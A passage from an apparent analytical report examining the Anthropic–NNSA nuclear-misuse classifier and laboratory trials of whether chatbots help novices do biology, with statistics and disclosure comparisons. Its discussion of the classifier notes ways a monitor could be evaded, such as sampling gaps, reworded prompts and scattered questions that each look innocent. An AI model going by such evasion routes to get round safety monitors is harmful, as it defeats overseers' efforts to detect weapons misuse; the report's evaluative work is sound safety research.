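
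Anthropic took the result to suggest that the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning", but the test was too small to support such a broad claim. The detection rate was measured on more prompts. The classifier missed 11 out of 219, which is compatible with a true miss rate between roughly 2.5% and 9%.

These ranges account only for chance. They assume that the invented prompts resemble what people type, but Anthropic acknowledged that the prompts were clearer examples than those it later found in real conversations. Someone who wanted help with a weapon would also have reason to make their requests less clear.

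Repeated testing and refinement could also have inflated the score. A classifier refined on the same prompts used to test it may score well on them but do worse on new ones. Developers avoid this problem by holding back some test prompts until the end. Anthropic's description doesn't mention a separate final set, and Axios reported that the company used the synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier.

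### Searching for rare cases

About three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning, whereas almost none of Claude's ordinary conversations will be, so the classifier's 96% accuracy on the test is a poor guide to how it will do in practice. If ten conversations in a million involve a real attempt to get help with a nuclear weapon, a program that labelled every conversation benign would be 99.999% accurate but miss all ten.

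With the detection rate from the test, Anthropic's classifier would catch nine or ten of the ten. The number of false alarms would depend on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate across all conversations | Benign conversations flagged, per million | Real cases among all those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 36,000 | About 1 in 3,800 |
| 1% | 10,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 1 in 110 |
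| 0.01% | 100 | About 1 in 12 |

The figure of ten in a million is an assumption, and the real number could be lower. With ten in a million, a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent in most uses, leaves a reviewer with about 1,000 innocent conversations to read for nine or ten real ones.

The table's top rows are probably too pessimistic. Most people use Claude for tasks like recipes and spreadsheets, which a nuclear classifier should almost never flag. The 3.6% limit comes from a test of nuclear-related prompts, and Anthropic says nuclear conversations are rare. If one conversation in a thousand were about a nuclear subject, a million conversations would include 1,000 of them. A 3.6% error rate on those would produce 36 false alarms, which one reviewer could read in a day or two.

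Anthropic can work out which estimate is closer, because it knows how many conversations the classifier flags and how many of those turn out to be harmless. It gave neither number in its announcement.

### What happened with real users

When Anthropic announced the classifier, it was already running on some of Claude's conversations as "an experimental addition" to the company's other safeguards. Anthropic did not say what percentage of Claude's traffic it monitored or how it chose the conversations.

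Whether Anthropic sampled conversations or users would affect who is caught. If it monitored 10% of conversations at random, a person who asked about weapons in a single conversation would have a 90% chance of escaping the classifier. A person who needed twenty conversations would have only about a 12% chance of keeping all of them out of the sample. If Anthropic instead monitored everything written by a random 10% of its users, both people would have a 90% chance of escaping.

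On real conversations, the classifier raised false alarms, which it had not done in the test. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with hierarchical summarization, a tool that reviews several flagged conversations together. With the extra context, the tool identified them as harmless discussions of current events.

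An invented test set contains only the subjects its writers thought of, so false alarms of this kind will probably come in bursts. A war or a missile test can lead thousands of people to ask about nuclear weapons in the same week. The classifier's false-positive rate would then rise just when it had more nuclear conversations to label.

A second stage of review can make a large number of false alarms manageable. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 harmless conversations and nine or ten concerning ones, as in the example above. If the second stage clears 95% of the harmless ones, 50 remain for a person to read. It will also wrongly clear some of the concerning ones. If it clears one in ten, eight or nine remain. Anthropic hasn't published error rates for this stage.

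The classifier also flagged deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic red-teamers who were running routine tests of Claude and didn't know the classifier was on. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red-teamers couldn't have adapted their prompts to the classifier. But Anthropic didn't say how many of their prompts the classifier missed. Unlike real offenders, the red-teamers also had no need to hide what they were doing from Anthropic.

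Anthropic gave no example of a real user the classifier had caught trying to develop a weapon, though there may have been none to catch. The company's claim that the classifier "works effectively" outside the test therefore rests mostly on conversations that the classifier flagged and someone then reviewed. Missed cases are much harder to find, since nobody normally reads a conversation that the classifier has labelled benign. Anthropic could estimate how many it missed by reviewing a random sample of those conversations, but if real cases are as rare as ten in a million, it would need a very large sample to find even one.

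### Monitoring or blocking

News reports differed on what the classifier does after it flags a conversation. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reported that it could "block" concerning conversations, such as those about building nuclear reactors. That example is wrong, or at least misleading, because Anthropic designed the classifier to leave ordinary discussions of nuclear energy alone.

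The word "block" is also doubtful. Anthropic wrote about monitoring and identifying misuse, but its announcement did not say that a flag stops Claude from answering. It did say that the classifier could identify concerning queries in real time, which would make blocking possible, and it warned that an overcautious system might refuse to help with nuclear engineering coursework.

If the classifier only monitors conversations, a false alarm does the user little harm beyond some loss of privacy, and Anthropic can take its time reviewing the conversation. But a person with bad intentions may already have the answer by the time anyone acts. Preventing harm would then depend on Claude's training to refuse dangerous requests, and the classifier would help Anthropic find the person responsible.

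A classifier can identify the account behind a conversation, but finding the person responsible may not be simple, because the account's owner may know nothing about the conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### Objections to the method

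Heidy Khlaaf objects that the classifier is pointless if Claude has never had access to nuclear secrets. Her objection concerns what Claude knows now, but Anthropic has publicly argued that it needs to watch whether models could give users dangerous technical knowledge as they become more capable. It makes sense to build a filter before a model is dangerous, since this one took more than a year of joint work. The classifier is also useful regardless of what Claude knows, because a person who repeatedly asks for help with a nuclear weapon may interest the authorities even if every answer is useless.

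Khlaaf's objection is more troubling for the test results. NNSA drew on its red-teaming of Claude when it wrote the indicators. If Claude knew too little to help with the harder parts of a weapon, the testers would have seen few really dangerous conversations and would have had to imagine the rest from their own expertise. NNSA's specialists are better placed to do that than anyone at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check how well they did it.

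Outsiders can't check much else about the classifier either. Anthropic hasn't described any way for users to tell that the nuclear classifier has flagged a conversation. A researcher who typed concerning prompts into Claude would see only its replies, and couldn't tell whether the classifier was monitoring the conversation at all.

Keeping the indicators secret makes sense because anyone who had the list could write prompts to avoid them. But Anthropic could publish the size of its test set, the share of traffic it monitors and the number of flags upheld on review without revealing any of the indicators. Outsiders could then use these figures to replace most of the assumptions in the calculations above.

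The most far-reaching doubts come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), which draws on workshops the industry body held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The nuclear-security experts there worried most about the theft of material that could be used in a weapon and the sabotage of a nuclear facility. In both cases, the attacker's main problem is getting past physical and computer security. The Forum concluded that strengthening the security of facilities might be a better focus than the capabilities of AI models.

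The Forum's conclusion is convenient for its members, which are AI developers that would have to pay for filters on their own products but not for better fences at a power station. Like OpenAI's argument from physical obstacles, the conclusion holds better for terrorists than for governments that already have nuclear material. The Forum also excluded weapon design because studying it requires classified information.

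Experts at the workshops were also concerned that a model could gather scattered public information about a facility and draw new conclusions from it. A filter that examines conversations could have difficulty catching this, because each question might look like ordinary curiosity or routine research. Hierarchical summarization reviews several conversations together, but Anthropic describes it as working on conversations the classifier has already flagged, so it wouldn't help if none of the questions were suspicious enough to be flagged.

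Anthropic described the indicators as signs of "nuclear weapons development". It didn't say whether they also cover theft and sabotage.

Changes in how people use Claude may also have made the 2025 test less relevant. Anthropic tested the classifier on synthetic prompts and exchanges. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic found that AI had carried out or coordinated the work in most of the hacking operations it described, often through several agents working together. An agent's record of a long task can contain hundreds of steps and very little text from the user. A classifier that does well on typed questions won't necessarily do well on such records, and Anthropic hasn't published results for the nuclear classifier on them.

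### Whether other developers have adopted it

Anthropic hoped that other companies would build similar classifiers with NNSA, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that they could easily do so. Much of the work should transfer, because a classifier labels text and a question about a weapon is much the same whether someone asks Claude or ChatGPT. Another developer with access to the indicators and synthetic prompts could skip the slowest steps.

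Wider adoption would also make Anthropic's filter more useful. If only one company monitors for nuclear misuse, a careful person can use another company's chatbot.

No other developer appears to have announced adopting the method. In January 2026, five months after Anthropic's announcement, the Frontier Model Forum listed classifiers among several possible safeguards and linked to Anthropic's account of its classifier. It didn't report that any other member had built one, and wrote of "substantial uncertainty" about which further measures were needed and which of them industry should carry out. The Forum's web page on its nuclear work links to the Axios article about the classifier but doesn't mention a shared version. Another company could be running a similar filter and keeping it quiet for security reasons.

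The method doesn't suit every model. Anthropic can place a filter between the user and Claude because it runs Claude on computers that it controls or rents. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, users can run it on their own machines without the filter. The developer would then have to change the model itself, for example by removing dangerous material from its training data. The Forum also mentions this option, but cautions that researchers don't yet know how well it works.

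### Whether Anthropic still uses it

Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced that it has withdrawn the classifier, or to have published new results for it since August 2025.

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers seven kinds of harm, including biological misuse and the development of conventional weapons, but not nuclear weapons. The omission is weak evidence about the classifier, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found. It may have left out minor nuclear cases or had none to report.

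The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic could also have affected the classifier. After President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products, an NNSA spokesperson said in March 2026 that the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). But the classifier draws on the government's expertise and runs on Anthropic's own systems, so the company could keep it running whatever the department decided about its own use of Claude.

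Anthropic would find it harder to keep the classifier up to date alone. It can adjust the classifier when news events set off false alarms, using only its own conversations and judgement. But it would need NNSA's help again to add new indicators or to confirm that a changed classifier still detects the conversations that worry weapons specialists.

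## Measuring in a real laboratory whether a model helps novices

NNSA and Anthropic could build a nuclear classifier from text alone, but in biology, text leaves out many of the skills an attacker would need. When OpenAI announced the Los Alamos study, it pointed out that someone may know a sample needs mass spectrometry, a technique that identifies molecules by their mass, and may even be able to write out the steps, but carrying them out correctly with a real sample is much harder.

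Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that lack of skill, more than lack of knowledge, often stops untrained people from doing complex biology. Microbes reproduce and the equipment for growing them is common, so governments can't restrict them the way they restrict plutonium and enriched uranium. If skill is one of the main remaining barriers, it matters a great deal whether a chatbot can teach it.

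Tests of a model alone also don't measure how well people can use it. On SecureBio's virology questions, novices using models scored 28%, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The comparison is rough because the novices may have used older models, but some of the gap probably comes from novices asking poor questions or not recognising good answers.

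Models can help novices a lot with biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites an experiment with eight sets of such tasks, in which novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The Los Alamos team wanted to know how much of this advantage would remain in a physical laboratory.

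### From a talking assistant to typed text

The study that OpenAI and Los Alamos carried out differed from the one they announced in July 2024. OpenAI had originally planned to test GPT-4o, a multimodal model that handles images and sound as well as text. A beginner could point a camera at unfamiliar equipment and ask about it aloud. OpenAI expected this to speed up learning because the beginner wouldn't have to describe the problem in writing.

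OpenAI planned to test experts as well as novices. Los Alamos National Laboratory expressed concern about non-experts in its announcement, but described the experiment as a test of "experts' abilities".

In the published study, all the participants were novices who typed their questions to o1. Romero-Severson and colleagues don't explain why they left out the experts. Leaving them out is a loss because people with some training may gain more from a model than beginners do, as Anthropic found when biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological attack.

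The researchers say they gave up on the multimodal version because most volunteers who tried it found the interface distracting and ended up relying on the written instructions. They had expected untrained people to respond better to speech and video than to text. Some volunteers complained that ChatGPT interrupted them with too many questions. Others disliked its voice or struggled to position the camera.

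ChatGPT also gave bad advice about equipment. It often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none, which caused considerable confusion. The researchers called this the "red-button" problem. It seemed to go away when they switched to o1 with "deep research", a mode in which ChatGPT searches the web and writes a long report. But volunteers found o1's answers too detailed, and reading them slowed the work down.

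The switch probably gave ChatGPT a fairer chance of helping, but it left OpenAI's original question unanswered. Romero-Severson and colleagues still expect vision and voice to be essential in an assistant for people with little skill.

### Three days at the bench

The ten volunteers, five with ChatGPT and the internet and five with the internet alone, had to make harmless *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin. The work had three stages:

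1. On day one, they put the gene for proinsulin into the bacteria and left them to grow overnight.
2. On day two, they grew a selected colony and switched the gene on.
3. On day three, they collected the bacteria for analysis.

All ten volunteers received the same task description and supplies, and each had to work out a procedure alone. A technician had already completed the task with these materials, so faulty supplies were unlikely to explain a failure. The researchers kept the volunteers apart to simulate an attacker who works alone, and watched them for safety.

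Volunteers who got stuck could get help from an expert, who might help them write another prompt but tried not to give away the next step. Volunteers who failed could try a second time after brief guidance from an expert on how to proceed.

This help makes the results harder to interpret, because a lone attacker would have no biologist to help. If the experts improved the ChatGPT group's prompts, some of that group's success was due to them. Helping people who were stuck in the internet group would have made ChatGPT look less useful than it was. The paper doesn't report how often the experts helped either group, so readers can't correct for it.

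### The results

On the first attempt, all five people with ChatGPT and four of the five without it passed day one. Most of the failures came on day two, when three of the five ChatGPT users passed but only one of the four remaining internet users did. Everyone who passed day two also passed day three.

| Outcome | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only | Fisher's exact test (two-sided *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
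| Passed all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.52 |
| Passed all three days within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.0 |
| Mass spectrometry confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 |

The counts come from the researchers' table of individual results, which doesn't quite match their text. In the text, one more person in the internet group succeeded on the second attempt, which would bring the group's total to two, but the same passage gives the total as three. The table lists two successes on the second attempt, so three is correct. Mass spectrometry confirmed proinsulin for only one of these two people, which may be why the text includes only one.

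A ChatGPT user also passed all three days without producing any proinsulin that the instrument could detect, so this happened to one person in each group. The daily checks mainly recorded whether the bacteria had grown overnight, which they can do without making proinsulin. Romero-Severson and colleagues defined success as detecting the product, so the last row of the table is the best of the three measures, and the two groups differ by one person on it.

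Of the six people who made a second attempt, four started again from the beginning. The other two, both in the internet group, have no day-one result for that attempt, so they seem to have resumed from day two.

### What ten people can show

Romero-Severson and colleagues say their study was too small to give statistically significant results, and they report no significance tests. The *p* values in the table and the calculations below are therefore not theirs.

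Suppose ChatGPT made no difference, and the same four of the ten volunteers would have succeeded on the first attempt in either group. Four successes can fall among ten people in 210 ways, and in 110 of these, one group of five has at least three of the successes. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 52% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if this figure is below 5%.

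Seven people had succeeded after two attempts, four in one group and three in the other. This is the most even split possible, so the *p* value is 1.0, the maximum. The five confirmed successes split three and two, which also gives a *p* value of 1.0.

With five people in each group, the study could have shown a significant benefit from ChatGPT only if all five ChatGPT users succeeded and at most one of the others did, or if four ChatGPT users succeeded and none of the others did. Even if ChatGPT really raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, a study this small would have only about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference.

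Researchers commonly plan for an 80% chance of detecting the effect they expect. By the standard approximate formula, detecting a rise from 20% to 60%, as on the first attempt, would take about 23 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 60% to 80%, as after two attempts, would take about 82 in each group.

The researchers describe their results as "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring", but the results are also consistent with no uplift, or with ChatGPT being a slight hindrance. The paper is much more useful as an account of what goes wrong in such an experiment, which is mainly how the researchers present it.

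### Five criteria for a good task

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing the laboratory task by five criteria, in order of importance:

- **Safety:** the task uses no hazardous materials, and no likely mistake can create any.
- **Resolution:** very few people in the control group can complete it. If most people can manage without AI, there is little room for AI to help.
- **Representativeness:** the skills, equipment and budget are those of the kind of attacker the researchers are worried about.
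- **Segmentation:** someone who fails one part can still attempt the next, which shows exactly where people fail.
- **Objectivity:** the results depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement.

Their own task was safe, and mass spectrometry gave an objective result. They acknowledge that the task had poor resolution, because volunteers without AI were mostly able to complete it. They add that the experts' help may have made the task look easier than it was. The task was also not fully segmented, because volunteers who failed on day two did not go on to day three in the same attempt.

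The criteria can also conflict. Researchers can raise resolution by choosing a harder task, but a task that needs expensive equipment no longer represents an attacker with little money. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect that finding a representative task with high resolution would take an immense amount of testing. They suggest starting with a representative task and making it harder by limiting the time, leaving out some reagents or mislabelling samples.

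Missing reagents seem a reasonable obstacle to include, since a person working in secret might not be able to buy everything. Mislabelled samples are more artificial. They would test whether a model can help someone diagnose an unexpected failure, which is a valuable skill, but the result would depend heavily on which mistake the researchers planted.

### The case for description

After running the pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They also think nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer. They would prefer researchers to record what participants do at each stage, what mistakes they make and how they use the model, and to give these observations as much weight as the success rates.

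The invented red button is their best example. It showed that beginners can fail when they try to apply a model's advice to a physical machine, which suggested that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. A success rate would not have suggested this safeguard. But the safeguard would inconvenience students, and a patient attacker could look for the manual.

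They offer a rule of thumb for the number of participants, which is to divide one by the estimated probability that an attacker would give up on the AI after a recent failure. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up, the group with AI should have about 100 people, so that the study can detect uplift that happens about 1% of the time.

The rule is hard to justify. An attacker's persistence and a model's usefulness are different quantities, and the researchers don't explain why one should equal the other. Even if both are 1%, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

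Their arguments against significance testing are also weaker than they appear. Differences between people are a reason to use larger groups and random assignment, as medical researchers do with patients, who vary just as much. Developers do need yes-or-no answers, because OpenAI has to decide whether a model counts as High risk in biology and Anthropic has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

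The pilot also didn't produce the detailed record that the researchers recommend. Apart from the table of passes and failures, the observations are short and informal, and many are about the multimodal version that the researchers abandoned. The researchers don't report how many volunteers tried that version or how many of them encountered the red button.

### A trial with 153 people

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which makes it possible to judge the argument. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

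The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The AI group could choose among the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all without their safety classifiers. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use such models. Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with safety supervision but no technical guidance. The scientists who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

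Three of the five tasks together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Hong and colleagues registered success at all three as their main outcome before the trial began.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
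| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on this outcome (*p* = 0.76, in a test for whether AI helped) or on any of the separate tasks. Growing cells came closest to significance (*p* = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded at it about six days sooner.

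The AI group made more partial progress. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of assembling DNA.

Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. Their best estimate is that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely helped modestly. It may also have made no difference or slightly reduced novices' chances of success, but it probably didn't triple them.

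The trial left out some of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't ask participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. They also barred them from studying between sessions, which an attacker could do.

### What the larger trial adds to the argument

Romero-Severson and colleagues were right that statistical significance is hard to reach. Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but only about 6% of people succeeded. This left the trial with about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the same formula as before, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

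The trial also shows a problem with the criterion of resolution. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, and the three core tasks met that standard. But almost nobody in the AI group could complete them either. A task can be too hard to reveal uplift as well as too easy, and researchers may not know which they have chosen until they have run the trial. Dividing the work into steps recovered much of the information, which strengthens the case for segmentation.

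The larger trial, though, is evidence against their view of formal comparison. Hong and colleagues had a control group and outcomes they could count, so they could put an upper limit on the likely benefit, which isn't possible with five people in each group.

They could also compare the results with predictions. Subject specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. The result surprised many of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. The forecasters also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift. Observations of how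 volunteers behaved would be hard to use in this way.

Registering the main outcome in advance also limits what researchers can emphasise afterwards. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a significant difference. Without a registered main outcome, a team might have made this its headline result. Readers of the Los Alamos table can likewise quote either a threefold advantage from the first row or three against two from the last, depending on how dramatic a result they want.

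A control group helps even with the kind of observation that Romero-Severson and colleagues value most. During the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups were about equally frustrated. If the researchers had watched only the people with AI, they could have attributed the disappointment to the difficulty of the work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from a description.

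The best design includes both a reasonably large comparison and detailed records. Researchers need the comparison to know whether a model helped at all, and the records can explain why it did or didn't.

### Bad advice as well as clumsy hands

Hong and colleagues kept the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks, which other researchers have since used to re-examine why AI helped so little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents SecureBio and the think tank RAND's analysis of the DNA assembly task. Before doing any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, which they could do entirely on a computer.

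The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several pieces, of which only some were right. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their final attempt, and four more used the wrong method of assembly. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 succeeded.

The success rate for the practical part could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the roughly 21% (12 of 56) it had appeared to be. The 41% may be somewhat too high, since people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes partly caused the low uplift. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, likewise told Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

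This result complicates the idea that a lack of practical skill keeps novices from misusing biology. If the models had mostly failed on hands-on technique, better text might make little difference. But developers can much more easily fix mistakes about which pieces of DNA to use, and they usually want to, because the same mistakes annoy legitimate biologists.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale, quoted in Hindustan Times, is more cautious, saying that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting DNA or RNA into cells and hoping for a virus. The same article argues that nobody can learn from a textbook alone why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it.

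The results of both trials are consistent with both views. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells in the Cambridge laboratory, although Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor. But fewer than one in five novices, with or without AI, assembled the DNA or produced the virus.

### No published trial with 2026 models

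No randomised laboratory trial with a model released in 2026 appears to have been published by December of that year. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September, still relied on the trial by Hong and colleagues for evidence about laboratory work.

The developer Reflection came closest in November, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It gave novices five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using either its own model, Beam, or a competitor's, Kimi K3. Specialists graded the plans, but nobody tried them in a laboratory. The participants could use only the model they were given, so the test compares the two models and doesn't measure how much either helps beyond what novices could find on the internet. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

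Rodriguez and colleagues expect newer models to do better. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the transcripts and handle badly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did. Novices often write such prompts, so this improvement could matter as much as the models' greater knowledge. So far, the prediction about novices is based on tests of the models.

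The Los Alamos results don't show whether today's models are dangerous when novices use them. OpenAI's o1 was about a year old when the paper appeared, and the study didn't establish whether o1 helped. The trial by Hong and colleagues is better evidence about that generation of models. Its participants used models newer than o1 and gained only modestly, so a large effect from o1 would be surprising, although the Los Alamos task was easier.

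Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that a consortium run one or more large studies rather than a trial for every new model. The consortium would identify where models help people and turn those points into automated tests that developers can repeat cheaply. For example, developers could show a model a photograph of an unfamiliar machine and ask how to use it. These tests would be only as good as the studies behind them, and they could miss a new model that helps people in a way no earlier one did.

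In a piece for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, a senior author on the larger trial proposes running a new trial about every six months to check whether the automated tests still predict what people can do (METR, 2026). The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a leading set of biology questions. Staffing it was harder, because it took four people more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models during the trial.

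This kind of schedule assumes that a developer can respond if a trial shows that a model gives novices serious help. The developer could tighten safeguards within days or weeks for a model running on its own computers, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

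## What is published and who can check it

A careful reader of the Los Alamos paper can see that its text and table don't match, because Romero-Severson and colleagues printed each volunteer's result. If NNSA's specialists made a similar mistake when they judged Claude's answers, nobody outside the government could notice it, not even Anthropic.

### How findings leave a partnership

A finding can reach the public only if someone permits its release and someone, often a different person, wants to publish it.

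Los Alamos gives documents it has cleared for public release a number beginning LA-UR, for "Los Alamos Unlimited Release". The laboratory's July 2025 newsletter article about the ChatGPT study, for instance, is LA-UR-25-26070. The number doesn't mean that outside scientists have checked the contents.

A weapons laboratory also has to make sure that a document contains no classified information before releasing it. A trained reviewer checks the document under government rules, and a developer can't publish against the reviewer's decision. An article about harmless bacteria should pass easily, but the reviewer might remove almost everything from an account of the warhead information Claude can provide. The reviewer can't require anyone to publish, so if NNSA sends Anthropic an unclassified score, the public will see it only if one of them chooses to release it.

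Developers control what they publish in their own blog posts and system cards, within the limits of classification and any agreement with the government. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes how the company decides whether to launch a high-risk model. A group of internal leaders assesses the remaining risks and advises management, and a board committee oversees the decision. These groups are all part of OpenAI, so readers of the system card depend on the company's account of its own product.

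Federal agencies write their own reports to Congress, though Congress can require a report by law and set its subject. The Department of Energy's report on the laboratories' self-directed research is public, so outsiders know what Los Alamos charges for its research fund. An agency can also put sensitive material in a classified report, which members of Congress can read but can't repeat to voters.

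### What the two partnerships have disclosed

The table compares the public record of the two main cases.

| | OpenAI with Los Alamos | Anthropic with NNSA |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the agreement | Does not appear to be public. The paper doesn't name the type of agreement | Does not appear to be public. Anthropic has given two different start dates |
| Model version | Public: o1 with deep research, after early attempts with a multimodal version | Public: Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Not public: whether the safeguards were on, and which later models NNSA has tested |
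| Test design | Public: the task, the groups and the measures of success. Not public: how often experts helped each group | Not public for the tests of Claude. Public in outline for the classifier |
| Results | Public: each volunteer's passes and failures | Not public for the tests of Claude. Public for the classifier, as percentages |
| Funding | Public: the laboratory's own research fund. Not public: the cost of the study | Does not appear to be public |
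| Outside review | The laboratory's ethics board approved the study. Anyone can examine the paper | NNSA checked Anthropic's classifier. No reviewer independent of both has been announced |

Nuclear secrecy explains why NNSA withholds the design and results of its tests, but it explains the other gaps less well. The Departments of Energy and Commerce published their 2024 agreement on testing models, including how they divide the nuclear work and how either can leave. NNSA and Anthropic could presumably publish theirs with some redactions. Disclosing the source of the funding wouldn't reveal how to build a bomb. The case for withholding the list of models NNSA has tested is stronger, because an attacker might use it to identify models that NNSA hadn't tested.

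Los Alamos National Laboratory disclosed far more, but outsiders had little part in reviewing the work before publication. The laboratory reports that its own Human Subjects Research Review Board approved the study and that every participant gave informed consent. Such a board mainly protects volunteers, and its approval doesn't certify that ten people are enough to support a conclusion.

### The newsletter and the paper

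On 2 July 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory said in its newsletter that a study's findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors", for good purposes or bad. Five months later, the researchers called the study a pilot, said it was too small for a statistically significant result, and claimed only that the results were consistent with uplift.

Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. The study included such a comparison, and on the best measure the two groups differed by one person. The laboratory could still defend the earlier wording, because its staff had watched beginners work with ChatGPT and may have seen it help them with particular steps, which would be "ways" in a loose sense. The newsletter article doesn't mention the comparison group or the number of volunteers, and it doesn't name the model, although the team had changed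 models during the project.

The article also makes the task sound more advanced than the paper does. The laboratory wrote that nonexperts learned to engineer bacteria "to produce and purify insulin". In the paper, the product was only proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, and the volunteers stopped after collecting the bacteria for analysis.

A classification reviewer would not have objected to any of this, because the exaggeration revealed nothing secret. The article went out with its LA-UR number, and for five months it seems to have been the only public account of the study's findings. A congressional aide who read it that summer could reasonably have reported that a weapons laboratory had shown that ChatGPT made novices better at genetic engineering.

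### Seventeen months from announcement to paper

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced the study in July 2024, and the paper appeared in December 2025. The researchers spent some of that time starting again with o1 after abandoning the multimodal version. Publication can also be slow outside government laboratories. The much larger trial by Hong and colleagues finished in August 2025 and came out in 2026.

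In its June 2025 post on biology, OpenAI said it expected its upcoming models to reach High capability. It said it was still investing in laboratory studies of novices but was putting safeguards in place "now". This was sensible, since a company that waited for the studies to finish would have released several models in the meantime.

The post has one sentence on the Los Alamos work, which states that OpenAI had worked with the laboratory "to study AI's role in wet lab settings" (labs where people handle liquids and living material). OpenAI reported no finding from the study and didn't connect any safeguard to it.

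One safeguard in the same post does resemble something the study might have suggested. OpenAI planned to train its models to give the general public only high-level explanations when a request could serve either medicine or misuse, and to hold back step-by-step instructions and help with failed experiments. Los Alamos's volunteers wanted that sort of help. The two OpenAI employees who helped the researchers could have told the company about the results long before the paper came out, but OpenAI could equally have thought of the safeguard on its own. The public record doesn't show which happened.

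More may still come out in the final technical report that the Department of Energy expects on the project.

### Reasons for keeping results secret, and their limits

Publishing some results would help someone make a weapon, and on warhead design, even an expert's grade on a model's answer can reveal a secret. Results can also expose weaknesses in the model. If a report included the wording that got a chatbot to cooperate, readers could immediately use it themselves. In its 2025 post, OpenAI said it was holding back details that could help "bad actors get around our safeguards". A test also loses much of its value if its questions are public, because they can end up in the next model's training data.

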